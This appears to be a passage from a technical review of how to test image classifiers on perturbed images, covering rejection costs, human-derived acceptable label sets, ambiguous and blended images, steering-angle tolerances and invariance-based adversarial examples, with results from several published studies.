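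The loss for one image is then the highest an attacker can cause. It is 1 if any change within the budget leads to a wrong label. Otherwise it is the penalty for the smallest change that the classifier rejects, or 0 if it rejects none. The total robust loss is the average over all images.

Suppose that the classifier never gives a wrong label to a handwritten 7 changed within a budget of 0.4, and that the smallest change it rejects has size 0.1.

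| Cost function | Calculation | Loss for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Step, α₀ = 0.1 | 0.1 is above 0.04 | 0 |
| Step, α₀ = 0.5 | 0.1 is below 0.2 | 1 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 1 − 0.1/0.4 | 0.75 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.75⁴ | 0.32 |

If some other change within the budget made the classifier output "1", the loss would be 1 in every row. If the classifier already rejected a change of 0.02, as CCAT does for most digits, the loss would rise from 0 to 1 in the first row and from 0.32 to 0.81 in the last.

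The same behaviour can thus count as faultless or as a complete failure, depending on a number that the tester picks. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a whole curve. For each α from 0 to 1, they forbid ⊥ for changes up to αε and permit it for larger ones up to ε:

E(α) = Pr[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ αε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y, or some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} ]

The robustness curve plots 1 − E(α), the share of images that pass. At α = 0, E is the robust error with detection, because ⊥ counts as an error only on the clean image. At α = 1, E is the ordinary robust error.

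A reader who knows the cost of rejections in a particular application can calculate the total robust loss from the curve. The loss is E(α₀) for the step cost and the area under E for the ramp cost with t = 1. In the example of the 7, E is 0 until α reaches 0.25 and 1 from there on, so the area is 0.75, as in the table.

Pass rates at the two ends of the curve can differ greatly. One of Chen and colleagues' own digit classifiers, tested with a budget of 0.3, passed for 95.8% of images at α = 0 and for no more than 0.4% at α = 1. The network it was built on, which never rejects, scored 89.3% at every α. Adding the option to reject therefore appears to make the system either somewhat better or almost useless, depending on which end of the curve a tester reports.

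### Rejecting near the boundary

Chen and colleagues also prove that a classifier can gain from rejecting some images without rejecting those changed only very slightly. Their Theorem 1 starts with a classifier f that assigns every image to one of two classes, dividing the space of all images into two regions. They build a second classifier from f that rejects an image, by returning ⊥, if it lies within a distance wε of the boundary between the regions, where w is between 0 and 1. It gives all other images the same label as f.

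This band protects against wrong labels. To get one, an attacker has to move the image across the boundary and out of the far side of the band. With a budget of ε, that is possible only if the image started within (1 − w)ε of the boundary, or if f already had it wrong. The drawback is that a small change may push a good image into the band. A change of up to αε can do this only if the image started within (α + w)ε of the boundary. Together these give

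E(α) for the new classifier ≤ R(f, ε′), where ε′ is the larger of (α + w)ε and (1 − w)ε

and R is the ordinary robust error. Whenever α is less than 1 − w, ε′ is smaller than ε, so the new classifier does at least as well as f and possibly much better.

Suppose the budget is 0.4, f labels every clean image correctly, each clean image lies at least 0.3 from the boundary, and the band extends 0.1 on either side of the boundary. A change of up to 0.2, half the budget, cannot bring an image into the band, so the classifier still labels it correctly. A change of the full 0.4 can carry an image at most 0.1 past the boundary, where the classifier returns ⊥, so it never gives a wrong label. Without the band, f would mislabel some altered version of every image less than 0.4 from the boundary.

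A wider band gives more protection but causes smaller changes to be rejected. For α above 1 − w, the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement, and Chen and colleagues show that the bound cannot be tightened in general.

Nobody can calculate the exact boundary of a large network, so the practical method searches for it. It alters the incoming image in small steps, within a small radius, to try to change the network's answer. If the answer changes, the system rejects the image. The search takes 10 or 20 extra rounds of computation for every image.

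On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, the method had a total robust loss of 0.097 under a step cost with α₀ = 0.05, compared with 0.994 for CCAT. With a budget of 0.3 and the same step cost, one version of the method had a lower loss than the same kind of network with a simple confidence threshold (0.042 against 0.061). Under a ramp cost with t = 2, it had a higher loss (0.130 against 0.075), because the method rejects many large changes and the ramp cost still penalizes those rejections. Since the choice of cost function may determine which system scores better, a tester has to settle it before comparing them.

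### Does a larger change justify rejection?

Both cost functions are based on the assumption that rejecting an image becomes more reasonable as the numerical change grows. Chen and colleagues argue that images with larger changes are often harder to classify. This is plausible when a single kind of damage gets worse on the same photograph, and it fits the decline in human accuracy that Shen and colleagues measured.

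The size of a change is a poor guide to how readable an image remains when comparing different kinds of change. Under Chen and colleagues' measure, turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1, the largest possible, though the digit is as easy to read as before. If the lettering on a foggy sign is only 0.1 darker than its background, a change of 0.1 can erase it. The step and ramp costs would therefore penalise rejecting the blank sign more heavily than rejecting the digit with one stray dot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a cost could also depend on the image itself, and leave that to future work.

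"Harder to classify" can also mean harder for the network but not for a person. On CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two budgets is 8/255, about 3% of each pixel's range, and people usually find such changes hard to notice. If correct means what a viewer can see, ⊥ is almost always wrong. The case for permitting it depends on what the surrounding system needs, since a car that slows down for no visible reason is still safer than one that misreads the sign.

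A tester could keep the two cost functions and replace r with a measure of visible damage such as Hu and colleagues' Δᵥ. That would handle the stray dot better, but one threshold would still not suit every corruption, because the limits they measured in people vary by corruption.

These measures can't be made into a test that requires the error signal ⊥, whatever cost function is used. The original label always passes, even when the change is so large that nobody can see the object any more. To fail a lucky guess, the tester needs a second threshold, beyond which any label counts as wrong. That threshold has to be based on evidence about when people can no longer recognise the object.

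### What rejection cost in a clinic

Rejecting images can cause problems in practice. Google developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and designed it to refuse poor-quality photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines its use in eleven clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it processed in the first six months.

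Nurses took these photographs during busy screening sessions, often in rooms that were not dark enough, and nobody had deliberately altered them. When the system rejected one, the nurses spent time trying to get a better picture, and a patient without a usable photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. For someone who had to travel and take time off work, the burden was the same whether the rejected photograph was slightly dim or completely unreadable.

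## Accepting more than one output

If a tester blurs a handwritten 9, some viewers may read the result as a 4 and others as a 9. The tester can accept both answers for such an image, because neither of the rules described so far fits it. Keeping the original label would fail a classifier that answers 4, though many people would give the same answer. If the tester requires ⊥ instead, both labels fail, though everyone can see a digit.

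Some tasks have more than one correct answer even when the image is clear. A car can take the same bend safely at slightly different steering angles, so a tester who accepted only one angle would reject other safe angles.

### Which labels count

The acceptable set contains every output that the test counts as correct for one perturbed image. For labels, a tester can build it from people's answers. Let s(c) be the share of viewers who choose label c for the perturbed image x′, and let τ be a threshold between 0 and 1. Then

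A(x′) = { c : s(c) ≥ τ }

and the classifier passes if f(x′) is in A(x′). Suppose six of ten viewers read the blurred digit as a 4 and four read it as a 9:

| τ | Acceptable set | Output 4 | Output 9 | Output 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | {4, 9} | pass | pass | fail |
| 0.5 | {4} | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.7 | empty | fail | fail | fail |

At τ = 0.5, the original label, 9, is not accepted. At 0.7, no label is accepted, so the tester has to expect ⊥ or drop the image. The shares add up to 1, so a set can hold at most 1/τ labels. That allows up to five labels at τ = 0.2 and only one above 0.5.

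Ten viewers are too few for a reliable result near the threshold. If 40% of all possible viewers would read the digit as a 9, a panel of ten has a 37% chance of giving five or more 9s, which would put 9 in the set at τ = 0.5. With 51 viewers, the chance of including 9 falls to about 7%.

Researchers have set comparable thresholds at very different levels. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, count any dissent as disagreement. In CIFAR-10H, where about 51 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they found disagreement on 64.4% of the images. Most of it was slight: the disputed images average about 0.12 on their scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the score when four of 51 people choose one label and the rest agree on another. At τ = 0.2, such an image would have only one acceptable label.

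Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated nearly 20,000 digits meant to be readable in two ways. They counted a digit as a success if the two intended labels together got at least 80% of people's answers and each got at least 10%. Each digit had only about six answers, so a single answer was enough for a label to reach 10%.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) uses bands from earlier work, in which a label is clear at a share of 0.75 or more, ambiguous between 0.25 and 0.75, and incorrect below 0.25. When compared with experts' judgements, the ratings mostly fell in the expected bands, though those for incorrect labels reached about 0.3. A τ of 0.25 would fit these bands. But the bands describe how people answer and don't measure the harm done when a system acts on a minority reading, so the tester still has to choose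 τ and justify it.

### Making images with two right answers

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as truly ambiguous if it has a nonzero probability of belonging to more than one class. This probability depends on the image and the task, not on any classifier. A digit that everyone reads as a 4 is not ambiguous, even if a network gives 4 and 9 similar scores. An invalid image is not ambiguous either, since it belongs to no class.

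Ordinary test data contains few ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test digits for which a standard classifier's predictions were least certain, and thought only 18 might be ambiguous. So they built AmbiGuess, which generates ambiguous images.

AmbiGuess uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then redraw it from them. Its autoencoders compress each image into two numbers, which place it as a point on a plane. Weiss and colleagues trained each autoencoder on only two classes, because if all ten digits share the plane, the path from the 0s to the 7s may run through the 4s. During training, a second network called a discriminator helps separate the two classes into clusters with a nearly empty gap between them. A point in the gap usually decodes to a digit with features of both classes.

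The discriminator also estimates how likely the point is to belong to each class, which gives the new image a label such as "55% 4, 45% 9". Weiss and colleagues removed test images whose two probabilities differed by more than 0.25, so the most uneven split they allowed was 62.5% to 37.5%. The new images have no seed, so a tester has no original label to keep.

To check the images, Weiss and colleagues trained four kinds of network on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits. The networks gave the likelier label for 53% of the ambiguous test digits, about as often as a coin toss between the two labels would. But their two highest-scoring labels were exactly the intended pair 95% of the time, compared with 32% for networks trained only on ordinary digits. Weiss and colleagues used the mixed training to make the digits familiar to the networks, so that any remaining uncertainty would come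 from ambiguity, but it also taught the networks the generator's own labels. The 95% is therefore good evidence that the images are consistent with their labels, and weaker evidence that people see two digits.

Weiss and colleagues also looked through 300 of the digits themselves and judged few of them to be bad. One of the bad ones was a supposed "0 or 1" that most people would simply call a 0. They left a full study with human viewers to future work. Wei and colleagues did show their generated digits to people, and for roughly a fifth of the images the two intended labels together got less than 80% of the answers. A tester who uses such images should therefore take the acceptable labels from viewers rather than from the generator.

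### Detecting ambiguous and unfamiliar images

Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 detectors, which monitor a classifier and flag doubtful inputs. The table shows results for three of them on handwritten digits. The adversarial images contain changes computed to fool the classifier, and the invalid images show clothes instead of digits. A score of 1 means the detector separates these images perfectly from ordinary digits, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

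| Detector | What it measures | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | how evenly the classifier spreads its scores over the labels | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| MDSA | how unusual the activity inside the classifier is | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | how badly an autoencoder redraws the image | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

A digit halfway between 4 and 9 makes the classifier split its scores between the two labels, and softmax entropy measures that split directly. A picture of a shoe may not split the scores, because networks sometimes process an unfamiliar image in nearly the same way as a familiar one and give one label a high score. An attacker can also raise the score of a wrong label to nearly 100%, which leaves no split to detect.

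MDSA and the autoencoder respond to unfamiliarity instead. They missed the ambiguous digits because Weiss and colleagues had put similar ones in the training data, so part of the contrast in the table comes from the experiment's design. In practice, an ambiguous image may well be unfamiliar too. Still, a tester who checks a detector only on unfamiliar images, such as pictures of shoes, learns little about how it will handle an ambiguous one, such as a 4 that could be a 9.

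### Either label, or an alarm?

Even when a detector recognises an ambiguous image, the right response is not obvious. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. They want the system to reject any input that is not an ultrasound image and raise an alert. If a proper ultrasound image does not show clearly whether there is cancer, they suggest returning a probability so that the patient can decide about further tests. Singh and Pakrashi prefer to send an image to a human expert when people and models are both divided over it.

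A classifier that can return only one label or ⊥ cannot report a probability, so whether it should answer or reject depends on the penalty for each outcome. In the scheme of Kato and colleagues, a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c. If the blurred digit has a 60% chance of being a 4, answering 4 has an average penalty of 0.4, so rejecting is better whenever c is below 0.4. If c is 0.45, perhaps because a rejection means a person has to travel to a clinic again, the system should answer.

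This calculation assumes that the digit is either a 4 or a 9, as it is when a tester blurs a 9 that someone wrote. If a generator produced a digit halfway between the two, there was no intended digit, so neither label is wrong. In that case, an alarm is useful only if someone can act on it.

To help decide whether ⊥ belongs in the acceptable set, the tester can offer viewers "cannot tell" as an answer and add ⊥ if at least a share τ of them choose it. Disagreement alone is not enough to add ⊥, because viewers who disagree may each be sure of their own answer. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people whether a photograph supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. When the five split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.76 out of 6, compared with 5.41 when they all agreed. Confidence on both sides is a reason to accept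 both answers, although this task differs from reading a digit because it also involves judging what follows from a picture.

### Steering angles

For numerical outputs, the acceptable set is a range. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that adds rain, fog, blur and other changes to road photographs and checks the steering angle that a network chooses. Requiring exactly the same angle before and after the change would produce many false alarms, so the tool passes the output for changed image i if

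(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human label for the original photograph, θₜᵢ is the network's output for the changed one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unchanged photographs. The tester sets λ, and a larger value allows more deviation.

The weakness is that the tolerance depends on the network's own error. The angles run from −25° to 25°, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the largest deviation that passes is 25° × √(λ · MSE). For the three networks that Tian, Pei and colleagues tested, this gives:

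| Network | MSE | Tolerance at λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 5.6° | 12.5° | 17.7° |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 6.1° | 13.7° | 19.4° |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 7.9° | 17.7° | 25.0° |

At λ = 5, an output that is 15° off fails for Rambo but passes for Epoch, the least accurate of the three networks. A network with no error on unchanged photographs would have no tolerance. At λ = 10, Epoch could turn the wheels as far as they go on a road where the human label was straight ahead and still pass.

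The number of reported failures therefore depends heavily on λ. For simple changes such as blur and small rotations, under the strictest filter, the number fell from 15,666 at λ = 1 to 95 at λ = 5 and 0 at λ = 9. The filter keeps a change only if a network's average error on the changed images stays close to its error on the originals. It is meant to exclude large rotations, which can alter the correct angle, but it would also exclude blur if a network failed badly on every blurred photograph.

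Tian, Pei and colleagues manually checked the failures reported at λ = 5, using a looser filter, and judged 130 of 6,339 (2%) to be false alarms, which suggests that most reported failures were real. They did not check the outputs that passed, which could include failures missed because the tolerance was too wide. A tester can keep the tolerance from depending on the network by setting the same tolerance in degrees for every network, for example based on how much several good drivers' steering differs on the same stretch of road.

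### Blended images

Blends seem to offer an acceptable set without any viewers. Mixup, a method for training classifiers, averages two photographs pixel by pixel and combines their labels in the same proportions. If w is the first photograph's share, then

blended image = w · x₁ + (1 − w) · x₂

blended label = w · y₁ + (1 − w) · y₂

An even blend of a bird image and a cat image gets the label "half bird, half cat", and a tester might accept either "bird" or "cat" as correct. This is reasonable only if people see the two classes in roughly equal proportions.

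In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), 70 people looked at blends running from one CIFAR-10 photograph to another and picked the one they thought others would see as an even mixture. On average, they chose about the true midpoint. But for 101 of the 249 pairs, the chosen midpoint was off by 0.15 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one version of the experiment.

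Another 81 people saw single blends, knew which two classes each contained, and estimated the proportions. Their estimates followed an S-shaped curve, changing quickly near the middle and slowly towards the ends. For some blends, the estimates were much further from the actual proportions. People judged one 50/50 blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% one class and 1% the other.

In a small follow-up, eight people could name any class, and 38.3% of the probability in their labels went to classes not in the blend. The exact figure is unreliable because only two people judged each image and the scoring method spread some probability over classes they had not ruled out. The result still suggests that a set of accepted outputs built from the blended classes can omit something viewers see.

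Individual viewers rarely see both parts of a blend. In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) showed 300 people equal blends of two photographs for a tenth of a second and asked them to write down what they saw. They named one of the photographs in 70.5% of trials, both in 6.0% and neither in 23.2%. Longer viewing would probably have helped more people find both, but a tester still cannot rely on one careful judge to list every acceptable label, and needs answers from several people for each image.

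### Sets that are too wide

Any classifier can pass if the acceptable set is large enough, as Epoch nearly could at λ = 10. A pass rate therefore means little without the average size of the sets. With ten possible digits, a program that guesses at random passes 12% of the time if the sets hold 1.2 labels on average, and 60% if they hold six. A pass rate of 92% with the smaller sets is a better result than 95% with the larger ones.

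The number of labels accepted for an image can understate how many errors a test will miss. Singh and Pakrashi found that when people disagreed about CIFAR-10 images, they tended to confuse similar classes, such as cats with dogs or deer with horses. Classifiers are likely to make the same mistakes, so accepting "dog" for a cat hides more errors than accepting "truck". A tester can guard against this by also reporting the pass rate for images with only one acceptable label.

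The tester should also fix the sets before running the classifier. Weiss and colleagues describe a generated digit, meant to be either a 1 or a 4, in which neither number is clear but a viewer who knows the intended pair can find both. A viewer who is told that the classifier answered 9, and is then asked whether the digit could be a 9, will probably find a 9 just as easily. The tester should fix τ in advance too, since they could otherwise lower it until the system passed. Reporting the pass rate at several values of τ avoids this problem, much as the robustness curve of Chen and colleagues does for rejection.

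### Scoring against all the answers

In a set of acceptable labels, a label that 60% of viewers chose counts the same as one that 20% chose. Recent work often preserves this difference by comparing a classifier's probabilities with the full distribution of people's answers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when the data are genuinely uncertain, this distribution is the correct training target.

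One common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common. Here are two invented classifiers and the digit from the earlier example:

| | 4 | 9 | 7 | Distance from viewers | Output | Result at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | | | |
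| Classifier A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.39 | 4 | pass |
| Classifier B | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 7 | fail |

Classifier B is slightly closer to the viewers' answers but outputs 7, which none of them saw. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that such measures generally assess whether the distributions match, not whether the decision is good. They can supplement a test that uses acceptable sets but can't replace it.

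Riedler and colleagues used this distance to score 13 vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. The models matched people's answers less closely when the evidence was a photograph than when it was a written caption. One model agreed with the majority answer 91.4% of the time for captions and 54.8% for photographs. Only five people answered each item, so the share who gave any one answer is always a multiple of 0.2, and small differences in distance between models mean little.

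Singh and Pakrashi's results show that the two kinds of test can give very different results. All eight of their networks gave the same label for 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which people had not been unanimous, and that label was wrong for only 8 of the images. A test with acceptable sets would pass nearly all of those outputs. But the networks' uncertainty matched people's disagreement poorly, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match.

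Singh and Pakrashi attribute the mismatch to training on a single label per image, which gives a network no information about how people's answers vary. Training on those answers can provide that information. When Wei and colleagues did this with their ambiguous digits, the correlation between one network's uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

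## Whether small pixel changes leave the label intact

A tester should keep the original label, expect an error signal or accept several outputs, depending on what the perturbed image shows. Many testers set a perturbation budget ε and assume that no change within it can alter the true label. The robust error relies on the same assumption.

Tramèr and colleagues give a counterexample from MNIST. They changed 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 and turned it into a 5. A classifier that has learned to ignore small changes may still answer "3", and a tester who keeps the original label would wrongly pass that answer.

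### Two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model give a wrong output. Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds. Both start from an image x that the classifier f labels correctly and require the changed image x\* to satisfy ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε. As before, *O* gives the true label.

| Kind | The classifier's output | The true label |
|---|---|---|
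| Sensitivity-based | changes: f(x\*) ≠ f(x) | stays the same, by assumption |
| Invariance-based | stays the same: f(x\*) = f(x) | changes to another class: *O*(x\*) ≠ *O*(x) and *O*(x\*) ≠ ⊥ |

The panda that a network calls a gibbon is a sensitivity-based adversarial example, and the 3 that became a 5 is an invariance-based one. A digit that has become unreadable cannot be invariance-based, because its true label is ⊥. It still counts as sensitivity-based if the classifier's output changes, because the sensitivity-based definition doesn't require checking the true label after the image is changed. For the same reason, if the true label changes to another class, a classifier that correctly outputs the new class counts as fooled.

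A classifier can have no adversarial examples of one kind and still be highly vulnerable to the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same research, gives the extreme case of a program that returns the same label for every image. Its output never changes, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier.

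The second case is closer to real systems. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, with pixel values near 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier first rounds each value to 0 or 1. A change of up to 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so rounding removes the change completely. But a person can see strokes at 0.4 brightness and may read a 4 where the classifier still receives a 1.

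Jacobsen and colleagues also show that each kind of attack can find failures that the other misses. In their example, a classifier must say which of two nested spheres in 500 dimensions a point is on. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. A sensitivity-based attack can move a point along the outer sphere until much of its distance from the centre comes from the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly places it on the inner sphere. An invariance-based attack can move an inner point along the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still places it on the inner one. Sensitivity-based attacks fail on the inner sphere and invariance-based attacks fail on the outer one, so a tester needs both.

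### Why no single budget prevents both

The underlying problem is that pixel distance does not match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with *O* if, for every image x,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever *O*(x₁) = *O*(x) and *O*(x₂) ≠ *O*(x)

Every image with the same label as x must be closer to x than any image with a different label. A distance that breaks this rule even once is misaligned, and pixel distance breaks it easily. Sliding a 3 slightly to the right may change far more than 20 pixels, but the image still shows a 3.

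They define the smallest change that gives an image x, with label y, a different label as

ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : *O*(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

Suppose that ε\* is 20 changed pixels for a particular 3, and that the shifted copy differs from it in 80 pixels. With a budget of 19, every legible image within the budget is still a 3, but a classifier can meet the requirement and misread the shifted copy. With a budget of 80, the classifier has to answer "3" for the shifted copy and also for the 5. Any budget in between has at least one of these faults.

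Lemma 4 in the paper shows that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Suppose someone had such a distance for handwritten digits. They could take one labelled example of each digit from 0 to 9, measure how far a new image is from each, and return the label of the nearest. If the new image shows a 3, alignment guarantees that the example of a 3 is closer than the other nine, so the answer is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images that it labels the same and 1 otherwise.

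Lemma 4 concerns a distance that ranks all images correctly, but a tester needs only a budget within which the seed images keep their labels. Even a crude distance can work if the budget is small enough, as in the panda example. An imperfect measure of visible damage, such as the one that Hu and colleagues used, can also be good enough for a limited range of changes. But the formula for the distance does not give the right budget, so someone has to find out from people how much the images can change and still keep their labels.

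### Changing one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues used 100 random MNIST test digits to measure how often the label can change within budgets that researchers use. For each digit, a program rotated training images of other digits by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, and slanted or resized them, then searched for a close match.

The program then made the original more like the match in one of two ways. The first limited how many pixels changed. The program grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to score how much each result looked like the new digit. The successful images differed from the originals in 26 pixels on average. The second limited how much each pixel's value could change, to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program blended the original with the match as far as that limit allowed.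 One of the researchers also changed 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

| Change | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, by program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
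| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

All of these people agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so they were reliable judges of ordinary ones. The results disprove the assumption that every change within these budgets preserves the label. They don't measure how often an ordinary test image loses its label, because the program and the researcher were both trying to change the label. The gap between 37% and 88% suggests that the program missed many changes possible within the same budget.

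The researchers then tested whether classifiers recognized the new digits, using only images for which people's most common answer had changed. The table compares three classifiers when each pixel can change by at most 0.3. Robust accuracy is the share of test digits for which an attack could not make the classifier output something other than the original label.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people on images with a new label |
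|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% |
| Network trained on attacks of up to 0.3 | 92% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS, another defended model | 77% | 0% |

The classifiers that score best on the usual measure never gave the new label. These agreement figures come from a small number of images, but the same pattern appeared at 0.4, where the ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the images and Binary-ABS on 8%. Both percentages are higher than at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a smaller change is less likely to alter a model's output, so an image that changes the label people give at 0.3 is a harder test.

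### A proof about the wrong label

The designers of one model had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a label other than the original. Tramèr and colleagues tested the model on their 100 program-made images at that limit. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63% (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

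People gave new labels to 37% of the program-made images and 88% of the hand-made ones. A program that simply repeated the original labels would therefore also have scored about 63% and 12%. The proof correctly shows that the output stays constant, but a constant output stays right only if the true label is constant too.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute such a model's good performance on ordinary digits to features that predict the label in the dataset but don't define it. For example, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image doesn't make it an 8, but it helps to predict whether the image is an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

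They prove that this can happen in a simplified task. The true label is the sign of one number, which is always ½ or −½. A second number is 1 or −1, and in the dataset it almost always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that reads only the second number has nearly perfect robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.99. But a change of just over ½ to the first number reverses the true label, while the classifier's output stays the same. Tests on the original dataset would not reveal this fault, because the two numbers almost never have different signs there.

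Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off in their own network. With ordinary training, it classified none of the sensitivity-based examples correctly and 80.0% of the hand-made images from the earlier study. After training on sensitivity-based attacks, those figures were 88.9% and 57.9%. After training on both kinds of example together, they were 79.0% and 71.0%. This supports the original finding, but only for the same dataset and hand-made images.

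They also had ten people label 500 of the program's images, because the program's own labels were unreliable. Further training cut the ordinary network's accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9% with the program's labels, but only to 95.0% with the human labels.

### An audit of CIFAR-10

A limit of 0.4 per pixel is nearly half the range from black to white. The usual limit for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about one thirteenth of that. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) checked whether changes this small leave the labels intact.

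They had trained the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the time. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it kept the original label for 73.71% of the 10,000 test images and got the other 2,629 wrong. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can describe pictures, tried to label the attacked versions of these 2,629 images and marked each answer as high or low confidence.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 727 images, or 28%, that Bartoldson and colleagues ruled invalid. (This is stricter than Riccio and Tonella's definition of a valid input, which accepts any label on the list.) They divided the 727 into two groups:

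- Deceptive images, 39% of the total, seem to show something else. Most of the people gave the same wrong label as the model. In one, a horse had come to look like a dog.
- Ambiguous images, the other 61%, do not clearly show the labelled object, and people did not settle on the model's answer either.

Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273. The model labels 7,371 of these correctly, so its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. By this count, more than a quarter of its apparent failures were on images that no longer matched their labels.

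The raters are a weakness, because all three people belonged to the research team and knew that the images had been attacked. GPT-4 was a poor fourth judge, since it gave the original label for only 44% of the images. But the rule favored the original label, since one confident person was enough to keep an image. A larger panel using a majority rule could well have ruled out more images.

Some images may also have been hard to label before the attack. The model's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 93.68%, so about 632 of its 2,629 errors should be on images it gets wrong even without an attack. The three people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. Since they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, they must have got more than a tenth of the clean ones wrong. The 727 therefore probably include some photographs that were already unclear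 or mislabelled. To isolate the effect of the attack, a tester would count only images that people could label before the attack but not after it.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. They tested people only on the 2,629 images that the model got wrong and assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right. They also extrapolate from models of many sizes and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. The two figures are close, but the first depends on an untested assumption and the second on a projection far beyond any model they trained.

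The same gap affects the revised score. Because the raters saw only the model's failures, removing images could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 successes may be invariance-based examples, where the change has altered what the picture shows but the model has kept the old label. If 5% of the successes no longer showed the labelled object, removing them as well would lower the score to 78.6%, and counting them as errors would lower it to 75.5%. The audit is good evidence that the benchmark contains false alarms, but 79.49% is not a reliable corrected score.

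### Why stronger models produce more misleading images

Attacks on a weak classifier seldom change what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared such attacks with attacks on robust networks, meaning networks trained on attacked images with their original labels (adversarial training). The researchers computed changes to fool each network and showed people the resulting images.

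The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab. They nearly always chose the original category when the changes were computed from an ordinary network, but chose a different one about 90% of the time when changes of the same size were computed from a robust network.

Gaziv and colleagues also steered people towards a category chosen in advance. At the largest budget in the main experiment, participants picked the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same budget, had no measurable effect. Random noise of the same size did not stop people from recognising the object, so a change has to be well chosen to work.

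A likely explanation is that a robust network no longer reacts to faint patterns that people cannot see, so an attack has to alter shapes and textures that matter to people too. The change is the same size as before, but people notice more of it.

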